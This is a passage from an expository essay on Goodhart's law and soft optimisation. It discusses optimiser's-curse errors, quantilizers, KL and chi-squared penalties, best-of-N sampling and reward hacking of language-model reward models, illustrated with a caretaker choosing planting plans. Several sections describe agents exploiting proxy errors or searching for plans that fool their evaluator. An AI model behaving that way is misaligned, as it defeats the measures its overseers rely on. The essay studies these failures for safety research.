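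| 2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

An estimate of 10 is almost certainly one of the unreliable ones, so he learns very little about the plan from it. Only estimates above about 130 would be better news than an estimate of 3, and these almost never occur.

The *AISC team report* gets similar curves from several toy models. In one, the spread of each action's error is random, and the expected true value first rises with the estimate and then falls back towards the overall average. In another, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value repeatedly rises and falls as the estimate increases, so high estimates are not the only ones to distrust.

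A caretaker who knows how the errors behave will choose a plan with an estimate near 3. That choice looks restrained, but it still maximizes expected value. If he wrongly believes that every error has variance 1, he picks the plan with an estimate of 10, expects 5 and gets 0.1.

The report describes this as a second level of Goodhart's law, in which the agent's estimated beliefs are a proxy for the ideal ones. In its last example, the proxy is informative for safe actions but nearly useless for unsafe ones. An agent with ideal beliefs can tell the two apart and avoid the unsafe actions, but with estimated beliefs the Goodhart effect returns. The agent could put a probability distribution over the ways its beliefs might be wrong, but that distribution could be wrong too. The team therefore hopes that Bayesian reasoning reduces the problem at the first level, but doubts that further levels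 help.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage from strong selection depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Normal distributions have light tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine how the average true value of options whose estimates exceed a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They assume that errors in the estimates are independent of true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without bound. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have much lighter ones, it falls back toward the average for all options.

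For example, suppose true values are standard normal and one plan in a million has an error above 100. Even a true value above 10 is far rarer than such an error. So when a plan's estimate is above 100, the cause is almost always a large error, and the average true value of such plans is close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two fairly small reward models, which rate language models' answers. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random or machine-generated texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The team also thinks that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. Future reward models might have heavier tails.

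El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy still tracks the target among the options with the highest scores. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation there falls to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm. With normally distributed targets and errors, the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the target has an upper limit and the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, Goodhart's law is strong. With more optimisation, the average true value of the selected options rises at first, then drops back to that of unselected ones.

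They derive a rough limit for such cases. If the correlation between proxy and target over all options is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. A correlation of 0.9 justifies discarding only about the worse half. A correlation of 0.99 justifies taking the top 14 per cent, and taking the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The limit is not universal. In one example where the targets also follow a power law, the harm begins only when the agent is selecting about one option in four million, whereas the formula gives one in 256.

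Errors that depend on the true value can be even worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance for every true value, but have heavier tails for worse outcomes. As an agent selects more strongly for a high score, it selects more of these worse outcomes, and the average true value of its selections falls without limit.

In a simulated recommender system, the designers know what the user likes but underestimate how far past recommendations will shift the user's stated wishes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

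### Features that no hypothesis mentions

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it leaves out something the person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. The human always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The agent's proxy includes only some of the features.

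Their first theorem is that if optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. If one were not, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature included in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the agent would not have finished optimising.

In one example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. An agent told to maximise only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

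A probability distribution does not help if every hypothesis leaves out the same feature, because their average leaves it out too. Under the theorem, the agent then drives that feature to its minimum, however carefully it weighs the hypotheses. If one hypothesis with positive probability values the feature, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent may still put few resources into it. In Armstrong's example, each unfamiliar variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and an agent maximising the expected mean invests a hundredth as much in it as in a known variable.

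The second theorem is about how bad the result can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, loosely speaking, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low if a feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this does not show that optimising a proxy makes things worse in practice. In Neth's example, true utility is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), where neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The theorem's condition also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can clearly fail for someone whose utility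 has a limit.

Neth's simpler condition is that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started. This follows almost immediately from the condition, so the dispute is over whether the condition holds. It is plausible for things like clean air or friendship, but less so for something people would trade away for enough of everything else.

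Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for decision theory, because a utility function rich enough to capture what people value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down will eventually fail under optimisation. Requiring only that the agent's preferences be consistent does not help, because an agent can consistently prefer terrible outcomes. Designers could stop the agent when outcomes start to get worse, but they may not notice in time if the harm is delayed or hard to measure. The theorem describes only where optimisation ends, so a proxy may still do a great deal of good before then.

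A proxy can fail even if it leaves nothing out. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives an intermediate state a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, but it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, so it gets a higher average score by never going on to the goal. Similarly, a caretaker who gets a small bonus for every day he owns saplings might never plant them.

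### The cost of staying uncertain

Designers could respond by making the distribution very broad, so that the agent protects anything people might care about, but the agent would then use resources to protect things that nobody values. In Armstrong's example, the agent that maximises the expected minimum puts about 90 per cent of its budget into variables that don't matter. If it knew which 105 do matter, it could raise each of them to 3.1 instead of 1, or to 9.5 if value grew in proportion to investment. A permanent loss on this scale would be enormous if the agent controlled much of humanity's future.

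Such an agent might also obstruct people trying to work out what they want, because their answer would probably differ from the average it serves. This is the problem of fully updated deference again. A broad distribution is therefore safer when it is temporary and people can reliably correct the agent later.

Some loss may still be worth accepting. Suppose Armstrong's agent can either protect all 1,005 variables or invest only in its best guess at the 105 that matter, and that omitting any one of those 105 ruins the outcome. If returns grow with the square root of investment, relying on the guess is better only when it has more than about a 32 per cent chance of being exactly right. If returns are proportional to investment, the threshold is about 10 per cent.

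## Whether to treat the unknown preference as an adversary

A caretaker who distrusts his probabilities can stop asking which plan is best on average and ask how badly each plan could turn out. He then chooses as if an opponent had picked the owner's taste to make him fail. One argument for soft optimisation starts from this attitude:

1. The agent cannot work out part of the preference, so its estimates contain errors.
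2. A search for the highest estimate favours actions whose errors make them look better than they are.
3. The errors in the chosen action therefore behave as if an adversary had put them there.
4. Against an adversary, a *mixed strategy*, which picks among several actions at random, can beat any single action.

The agent should therefore randomise among good-looking actions instead of always taking the top one.

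### Whether errors behave like an opponent

The agent's estimates contain errors, and because of the optimiser's curse, a search for the best option tends to pick one that looks better than it is. An agent with the right probabilities corrects for this, so the argument for treating the unknown preference as an adversary applies mainly to errors that the agent cannot model.

Even those errors may differ from an opponent's, because an opponent responds to the agent's policy. If the caretaker always took the top plan, an opponent would make sure that plan was bad. In the earlier example with 1,000 planting plans, the errors were fixed before he chose, so the top plan is still his best choice, worth about 2.3 on average. If he guarded against an opponent by picking at random from the best-looking tenth of the plans, he would average only about 1.2, a loss of almost half the value.

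Some errors do respond to the agent, as when the cobra breeders changed their behaviour because of the reward. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests avoiding a superintelligent adversary in the first place. Demski replies that an adversary could also arise inside the agent. If the agent searches a rich enough set of hypotheses, some of them may contain optimisers with their own goals, called mesa-optimisers.

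Demski's main answer is that the adversary need not exist. It is a convenient way of stating a guarantee that a policy does well enough whichever of a set of possibilities is true. Finding such a policy is the same mathematical problem as playing against someone who knows the policy and picks the worst possibility. The agent gives up some average value to obtain the guarantee.

With this answer, the designer no longer has to show that errors behave as if an opponent chose them. But the designer must still choose which possibilities the guarantee should cover, and that choice determines whether the agent should randomise.

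### When an adversary makes randomness useful

Suppose the adversary can lower the value of every action by up to 3. It will lower them all by 3, so the ranking stays the same and the agent should still take the top action. Mixing in other actions would lower the average estimate, and the adversary would still subtract 3. If the adversary can lower the value of unfamiliar actions by more, the ranking may change and the agent becomes more cautious, but it should still take the new top action rather than mix in others.

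In the field example, the adversary chooses the owner's taste, and the maximin choice is to leave the field alone, which guarantees 2. Randomising cannot improve on this, because no mixture of the two plantings guarantees more than 0.

If the caretaker has to plant something, it helps to choose by coin toss. Either planting alone could be worth −10, but the coin toss has an expected value of 0 whichever taste the adversary picks, because a taste that makes one planting bad makes the other equally good.

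The mix helps only if the adversary must choose a taste before the coin lands. If it can see the result first, it always picks the other taste, and the caretaker gets −10. A real owner's taste doesn't depend on the coin, so the mix works with her, but it may fail against a rival who can watch what the caretaker does. The guarantee is also only an average, and there is still an even chance of −10. If the caretaker could plant half the field with each, and the owner valued each half in proportion to its size, he would get 0 for certain without tossing a coin.

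The guarantee also gives up expected value if the chance that she prefers orchards really is 0.7, because planting an orchard is then worth 4, while tossing the coin is worth 0.

### Ranges of probabilities

Maximin ignores probabilities. A less extreme rule lets the adversary choose only from a range of probabilities consistent with the evidence. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models* (2025) credits this rule, *maxmin expected utility*, to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). The agent finds each action's lowest expected value over the range and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

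Suppose the caretaker thinks the probability of orchards is between 0.55 and 0.8. An orchard's lowest expected value is 20 × 0.55 − 10 = 1, so he leaves the field alone. If the range were 0.65 to 0.8, the lowest value would be 3 and he would plant an orchard.

If he has to plant something, he should plant an orchard under either range, because a coin toss guarantees only 0. Tossing a coin helps only if the adversary can choose probabilities on both sides of one half, the point at which the two plantings are equally good.

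*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies the same idea to agents that learn. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent maximises its expected value under the worst distribution in the set. The theory is meant for cases where realizability fails. For example, a hypothesis could be that the owner visits the nursery every Monday, with no assumption about what she buys. That hypothesis can be correct even if her purchases follow a pattern too complicated for the caretaker to describe.

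If an agent with a set of distributions updates each one by Bayes' rule and then assumes the worst again, it may abandon a plan that was best when it started, because a different distribution may now be the worst. Infra-Bayesian agents prevent this by also recording, for each distribution, how probable it made the observation and how well the agent would have done had it observed something else.

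Kosoy and Appel's theory deals mainly with an unknown environment, so a designer applying it here would have to treat the owner's preference as a hidden part of that environment. The theory would not automatically make the caretaker soft, for the same reason that a range of probabilities does not.

Worst-case reasoning can also work when the true preference is missing from the list of candidates. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that it can, as long as every plan that is unacceptable under the true preference is also unacceptable under at least one candidate. For example, suppose the caretaker considers only an orchard lover and a meadow lover, but the owner wants half orchard and half meadow. If she dislikes a field full of trees or a field full of flowers, the meadow lover would also reject the trees, and the orchard lover the flowers. A caretaker who avoids every plan that either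 candidate hates will therefore avoid both fields.

### Minimax regret

Maximin can fail to give any guidance. Suppose the owner might be so unhappy with the field that all three options, including leaving it alone, are worth −10 to her. Each option's worst case is then −10, so the three tie under maximin.

*Minimax regret* avoids this by comparing each action with the best one available. The regret of an action under a given preference is how much more the best action would have achieved, and the rule takes the action whose largest regret is smallest. An unhappy owner who values everything equally adds no regret, so only the other two candidates matter:

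| Action | Regret if she likes orchards | Regret if she likes meadows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an orchard | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plant a meadow | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Leave the field alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The caretaker leaves the field alone. If he had to plant something, an even mix would reduce his largest expected regret from 20 to 10.

One weakness of the rule is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose he could also build a walled orchard, worth 30 to an orchard lover and −30 to a meadow lover. The largest regret from leaving the field alone is now 28, because an orchard lover would miss out on the walled orchard. The largest regret is still 20 for an ordinary orchard, and it is 40 for both the meadow and the walled orchard. If he must pick a single action, he now plants an ordinary orchard, although he has learned nothing that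 makes an orchard lover more likely.

Wang and Boutilier's method keeps every utility function that fits the person's answers so far and looks for questions that will reduce the largest regret. In the field example, a reliable answer reduces it from 8 to 0, so the caretaker would give up as much as 8 to ask. The expected benefit of asking is 6 if orchards have a probability of 0.7 and only 0.2 if they have a probability of 0.99, but the regret calculation gives 8 in both cases.

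Unreliable answers create the opposite problem, because a reply that might be wrong does not rule out either taste and so leaves the largest regret at 8. A caretaker who used no probabilities would therefore put no value on a letter that is 90 per cent accurate.

### Adversaries with a limited budget

An adversary gives the agent more reason to randomize if harming one action leaves the adversary less able to harm the others. Suppose two plans have estimated values of 10 and 9, and the adversary can subtract 6 in total. If the agent always takes the first plan, the adversary can subtract all 6 from it, leaving 4. If the agent picks each plan half the time, the average estimate is 9.5 and the average loss is 3 however the adversary divides the 6, so the agent is guaranteed an average of 6.5.

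Such a budget is hidden in a common technique for training AI systems. A designer gives the agent a reference distribution π₀ over actions and penalises it for moving away from this distribution. The agent chooses a policy π, which gives each action a probability, to maximise

Σ π(a) · r(a) − (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here r(a) is the estimated reward. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of π from π₀. It is zero if the agent follows the reference distribution and grows as the agent favours actions that are rare in that distribution. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

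Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse the adversary that corresponds to this penalty. It can subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative amount is an increase, as long as

Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1

The link between the two takes a few steps to prove:

1. Let w(a) = π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)). The adversary's rule then requires the numbers w(a) to sum to at most 1.
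2. Rearranging gives Δ(a) = (1/β) · log(w(a)/π₀(a)), so the agent's expected loss is (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log(w(a)/π₀(a)).
3. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, this loss is largest when w equals π. The largest loss is therefore exactly the penalty in the agent's objective.

An agent that maximises the penalised reward is therefore maximising its worst-case reward against this adversary. The best policy is

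π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(β · r(a))

This policy, π*, maximizes the agent's objective because the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence of π from π*, which is smallest when the two are the same. With a uniform reference distribution, π* has the form of the Boltzmann model of human choice, but here the agent uses the formula to choose its own actions.

Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, the reference distribution is uniform and β is 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27.

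| Policy | Average estimated reward | Penalty | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Take it with probability 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Take each half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the agent follows the best policy, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 0.62, so the agent cannot gain by changing its probabilities. This indifference is typical of mixed strategies in equilibrium.

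Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's choices in a small grid world, where a robot earned 5 for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. When the robot was next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protected the robot against larger changes but lowered its guaranteed reward.

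The adversary's budget forces it to raise some rewards, even though this helps the agent. It can lower one reward only if it raises another, and it can never lower the average reward under the reference distribution. The guarantee therefore does not cover a simple overestimate of the best-looking action, which is the kind of error that worried us. Suppose the second action is worth 0, as estimated, but the first is really worth only 0.5. The policy's average reward is then 0.37, well below the guaranteed 0.62.

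The shape of the penalty also matters. Brekelmans and colleagues compared KL divergence with a related family of penalties, using two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With β at 10 and a uniform reference distribution, the agent took the better action about 95 per cent of the time under the KL penalty and every time under one of the others. A penalty can therefore protect an agent against some changes in reward while still letting it always choose the action with the highest reward.

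### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a soft optimiser called the *quantilizer* for cases where the estimate leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market but given no goal of avoiding a crash.

A quantilizer has a reference distribution π₀ and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour. If q is 1, it imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches 0, it converges on the highest-ranked action in that distribution. The soft optimiser that discarded the worst of three actions in the field example was a quantilizer with q = 2/3.

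Suppose each action has a hidden cost h(a), which is never negative. The agent does not know these costs, but their average under the reference distribution is at most k. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore

Σ π_q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · h(a) ≤ k/q

where π_q(a) is the probability that it takes action a. A 0.1-quantilizer can expect at most ten times the hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times, wherever the costs lie.

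For example, suppose local gardeners use ten planting plans equally often, and the caretaker estimates the plans' values as 1 through 10. The plans' hidden harms average at most 0.5, so they total at most 5.

| Strategy | Average estimate | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the top plan | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pick from the top three | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Pick from all ten | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

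Picking from the top three gives the best guarantee of any strategy in this example. The general proof that a quantilizer is optimal against this adversary also takes only a few steps:

1. Take any strategy and find the action whose probability it has multiplied most, compared with the reference distribution. Call that factor 1/q.
2. The adversary can put all the hidden cost on this action. Its average under the reference distribution is still k, but the strategy's expected cost is k/q.
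3. No other strategy that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q can have a larger worst-case cost. The best of these strategies is therefore the one with the highest average estimate.
4. To get the highest average estimate, the agent raises the probabilities of the top-ranked actions as far as the limit allows and gives the rest zero. This is the q-quantilizer.

If a strategy ever takes an action that the reference distribution does not include, its loss has no limit, because the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without changing the average loss under that distribution.

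In the field example, suppose the reference distribution gives the three actions equal probability, and the owner may have concerns that neither candidate taste includes. Always planting an orchard then guarantees 4 − 3k, while the two-thirds quantilizer guarantees 3 − 1.5k. The quantilizer has the better guarantee if the average hidden cost may exceed two thirds, and the orchard does if that cost is certainly smaller.

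Demski likes this feature of quantilizers because it lets an agent that knows more about the preference safely optimise harder. For instance, if the limit on the average hidden cost is halved, the agent can halve q and face the same worst-case loss.

A simpler way to keep an agent close to ordinary behaviour does not give this protection. *when to use quantilization* considers an agent that adds each action's estimated value to a score for how common the action is, then takes the action with the highest total. This agent still tends to settle on one action, and an adversary can put all the hidden loss on that action. If there are very many actions, each one is rare in the reference distribution and the possible loss is enormous. A penalty keeps the agent from settling on one action only if it applies to the whole distribution of the agent's choices.

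The quantilizer's adversary can also penalize rare actions much more than the one behind the KL penalty. Suppose an agent always takes an action that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference distribution. The KL adversary can reduce the agent's expected reward by at most 13.8 when β is 1, while the quantilizer's adversary can reduce it by 500,000 when k is 0.5.

### Hidden benefits

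The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the agent's estimates leave out only harms. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers estimates that may also leave out benefits. The total hidden effect must still average no worse than −k under the reference distribution. But the adversary can now add benefits to actions the agent avoids, offsetting greater harms from the actions it takes.

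With the same ten plans and k at 0.5, the best strategy depends on how far hidden effects can change a plan's value:

| Largest hidden cost | Largest hidden benefit | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | Pick from the top three | 7.33 |
| No limit | 2 | Pick from the top seven | 5.43 |
| 4 | No limit | Always use the top plan | 6 |
| No limit | No limit | Pick from all ten | 5 |

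When costs have a limit of 4 but benefits have none, the adversary can impose the full cost of 4 on every plan the caretaker might use, and keep the average within budget by placing a huge benefit elsewhere. The budget then no longer protects the caretaker, so he should optimise fully. Carey proves that in this case either full optimisation or pure imitation has the best guarantee. In this example, imitation would have the better guarantee if the limit on costs were above 5.

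If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the gardeners has any guarantee. Suppose the caretaker uses one plan slightly more often than the gardeners do and another slightly less often. The adversary can attach a vast harm to the first plan and a vast benefit to the second, chosen so that they cancel out for the gardeners. The caretaker gets more of the harm and less of the benefit, so he loses as much as the adversary likes.

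*When to use quantilization* argues that limits on hidden effects are generally unrealistic for AI systems, whose actions could do astronomical good or harm. For a fully general autonomous task, there may be no limit on either costs or benefits, so imitation is the only option left. Quantilizers may suit narrower tasks if modest improvements on human performance are enough, people have expressed everything important in either the estimate or their own behaviour, and the agent does not make rare but hugely valuable side effects less common. Whether any important task meets these conditions remains an open question.

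Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recordings of people playing:

- In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its reward was for moving to the right.
- In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward without falling, but its reward was for leaning forward.
- In the third, a pinball player earned the game's score, but the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points.

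The quantilizers earned more true reward than the hard optimisers in all three environments. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than plain imitation for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden effect could only lower the true reward, so it did not predict where quantilizers would help most. One possible reason is that the programs had only a limited number of recordings and could only approximate a true quantilizer.

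### Whether the guarantee is worth having

An adversarial interpretation is weak evidence that a method is safe, because nearly every such method has one. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that the best policy for a regularised objective, which adds a penalty or bonus for the shape of the policy, is also best for some worst-case reward function. The objective must be concave, a mild condition which means that a blend of two patterns of behaviour scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores. The result covers the KL penalty, imitation of an expert, and even a bonus for unpredictable behaviour when there is no reward at all.

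The proof does not show that the worst-case reward function resembles anything a person might want. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the worst-case function makes both actions worth 0.62, so every policy is optimal under it, including one that always takes the first action.

A change that affects no decision can also change the adversary. Suppose the designer replaces the KL penalty in that example with a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. This adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the agent still takes the first action with probability 0.73, but the corresponding adversary now raises both rewards to 1.31. It would be hard to call that protection against bad outcomes, so Brekelmans and colleagues prefer to analyse the KL version.

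The reference distribution matters just as much. If it gave the better action a probability of only 0.01, the penalised agent would take that action less than 3 per cent of the time. The agent would still have a guarantee, but of only 0.017. A designer who claims that a penalty makes an agent safe has to show that the adversary's options include the mistakes people actually make.

Trying to guard against too many possible preferences can paralyse the agent. A caretaker following maximin leaves the field alone only because that option is safe under every preference the caretaker considers. It is no longer safe if the owner might hate to see the field neglected. If a worst-case agent considers enough possible owners, it can find one who would hate any given plan.

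A commenter on Demski's essay defends a milder form of this reasoning. Before trying an unusual idea for making an alien pet happy, a careful keeper would look for an explanation that fits everything they have seen so far but would mean the idea kills the pet. An agent could do the same, and ask a person whenever it found such an explanation. But if there is no limit on how far-fetched the explanations can be, the agent will always find one.

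The commenter also suggests forbidding any plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of falling below some minimum value, but acknowledges that both numbers are arbitrary. If the minimum in the field example were 0, the caretaker could plant an orchard only if he were more than 95 per cent sure that the owner wanted one. This is less cautious than maximin, under which he would leave the field alone even if he were 99 per cent sure. But the rule again depends on his probabilities, so it protects the owner only if they are roughly right.

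### Agents that do not search for flaws

All these methods assume that the agent searches for plans that score highly on some evaluation. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, objects to that design because an agent that wants a high evaluation has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator. Designers then have to build an evaluator that the agent can't fool, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable. Turner would rather build agents that care about the outcome itself and use evaluations only as a tool.

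A caretaker who wants the owner to enjoy her field does not search every possible plan for the one that impresses him most. If he noticed that a glossy catalogue made him overrate everything in it, he would put it away, because following it would lead to a worse field. He would keep reading if he wanted only to give his plans high marks. On this view, the adversary appears because designers have built an agent whose aims conflict with judging accurately.

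Turner's objection shows that an agent need not deliberately look for its evaluator's mistakes. But even a well-meaning caretaker has to choose between plans, and choosing the highest estimate favours plans whose value he has overestimated. In the example with 1,000 plans, he overestimated the winner by about 2.3 before any correction. If he thought of only ten plans, he would overestimate the best-looking one by about 1.1, but it would also be worth only 1.1 on average instead of 2.3.

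His good intentions help if they lead him to think of better plans, which resembles choosing a good reference distribution. They also help if they lead him to notice suspicious estimates, but that requires some knowledge of how his estimates go wrong. Turner's proposal also requires designers to train an agent that cares about the owner's enjoyment itself, and nobody has a reliable method for doing that.

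## How soft optimisers work and where they fail

Soft optimisers differ in how they shift probability from ordinary actions to those with high estimated value. The method determines how often the agent can take an action that was originally rare, and so how much harm a rare but serious error can do.

### How far each method departs from ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution and multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 1/q.

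In best-of-N sampling, the agent can only choose among its N draws, so no action becomes more than N times as likely. Let u be an action's rank among ordinary actions, from 0 for the lowest estimate to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, the method multiplies the action's probability by N · u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all rank lower. The KL divergence from the reference distribution is then ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100.

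Designers who train language models on human ratings usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. If the reward estimates run from 0 to R, the best policy under this penalty can multiply an action's probability by as much as e^(βR), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Sampling exactly from this policy is impractical for a language model because it requires summing over every possible continuation of a text. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a substitute that takes less compute, called Best-of-Poisson. It is best-of-N where N is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. For the same average estimate, its KL divergence exceeds the best policy's by at most 0.007. They also study soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, favouring high estimates to an adjustable degree.

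A chi-squared penalty replaces the KL divergence with half the average of (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)² under the reference distribution. Because of the square, raising a rare action's probability a long way becomes very expensive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the best policy, which in the notation used here is

π(a) = π₀(a) · max{0, β · (r(a) − λ)}

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions with estimates below λ get no probability, and above it the multiplier rises in a straight line to at most 1 + βR. With R = 1 and β = 10, the largest possible multiplier is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

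The ten planting plans from the quantilizer example show how the methods differ at equal strength. Local gardeners use the plans equally often, the estimates are 1 to 10, and the hidden harms total at most 5. Each method below has an average estimate of about 9:

| Method | Setting | Chance of the top plan | Largest expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fraction | q = 0.3 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 1 | 40% | 2.0 |
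| Best-of-N | N = 6 | 47% | 2.3 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 |

The chi-squared policy picks the top four plans with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The gaps are small here because there are only ten plans, but they can become enormous when some high-scoring actions are very rare.

An *aspiration-based* agent has a target level instead of a penalty. It chooses plans so that their average estimated value equals the target, and it gains nothing by exceeding it. An agent that aimed for at least the target would have a reason to keep raising its chance of success, like the machine that paints one car pink. But the target alone does not keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour. A caretaker aiming for 8 could always use the plan rated 8, or use the plan rated 10 seven times in nine and the one rated 1 otherwise. The designer needs a second rule to choose between these options.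 If that rule is to stay as close as possible to the reference distribution in KL divergence, the result is the KL-penalised policy again, with the target setting β. The target also applies to the estimated value rather than the true one, so a caretaker who overrates his plans by 2 on average aims for 8 and gets 6.

### Setting the strength from evidence

Suppose the true value of a plan with rank u is u − u^100. True value rises with the estimate until about the top 5 per cent of plans, then falls to zero at the very top.

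| N | Average rank of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The caretaker sees only the middle column, which keeps improving as N rises. But the best N is 10, and by N = 100 he has lost everything he gained from selecting.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. It may rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking, or fall and then rise. Because there is at most one turning point, the best strength is easy to search for. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the strength at which further selection stops helping.

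The true scores can come from people, for example, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. A caretaker with enough of them could also correct his estimates. In the example, he would learn that plans ranked near 0.95 are the best and pick one of those. Its true value would be 0.945, which is better than any N achieves. Tuning the strength makes most sense when there is enough evidence to choose one number but not enough to correct the whole curve.

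Huang and colleagues relate the best strength to two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary answers. The other is *coverage*, C = Σ π*(a)²/π₀(a), where π* is the good policy that the agent hopes to match. C is large if good answers are rare under the reference distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

R · C/N + ε · √N

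The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to appear, and the second grows because more misleading answers appear too. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1 for N = 10, 0.19 for N = 160 and 1 again for N = 10,000.

Their own algorithm samples from the chi-squared policy. It draws many answers, estimates λ from them, then accepts or rejects answers at random so that the accepted one follows the formula. With β at about √C/ε, its shortfall is at most about ε · √C, or 0.03 in the example. They prove that no method can guarantee less than a quarter of that. Once β is fixed, drawing more answers never pushes the result below the guaranteed level. In best-of-N, by contrast, N sets both the amount of searching and the limit on selection. But designers usually know neither C nor ε, so they still have to tune β.

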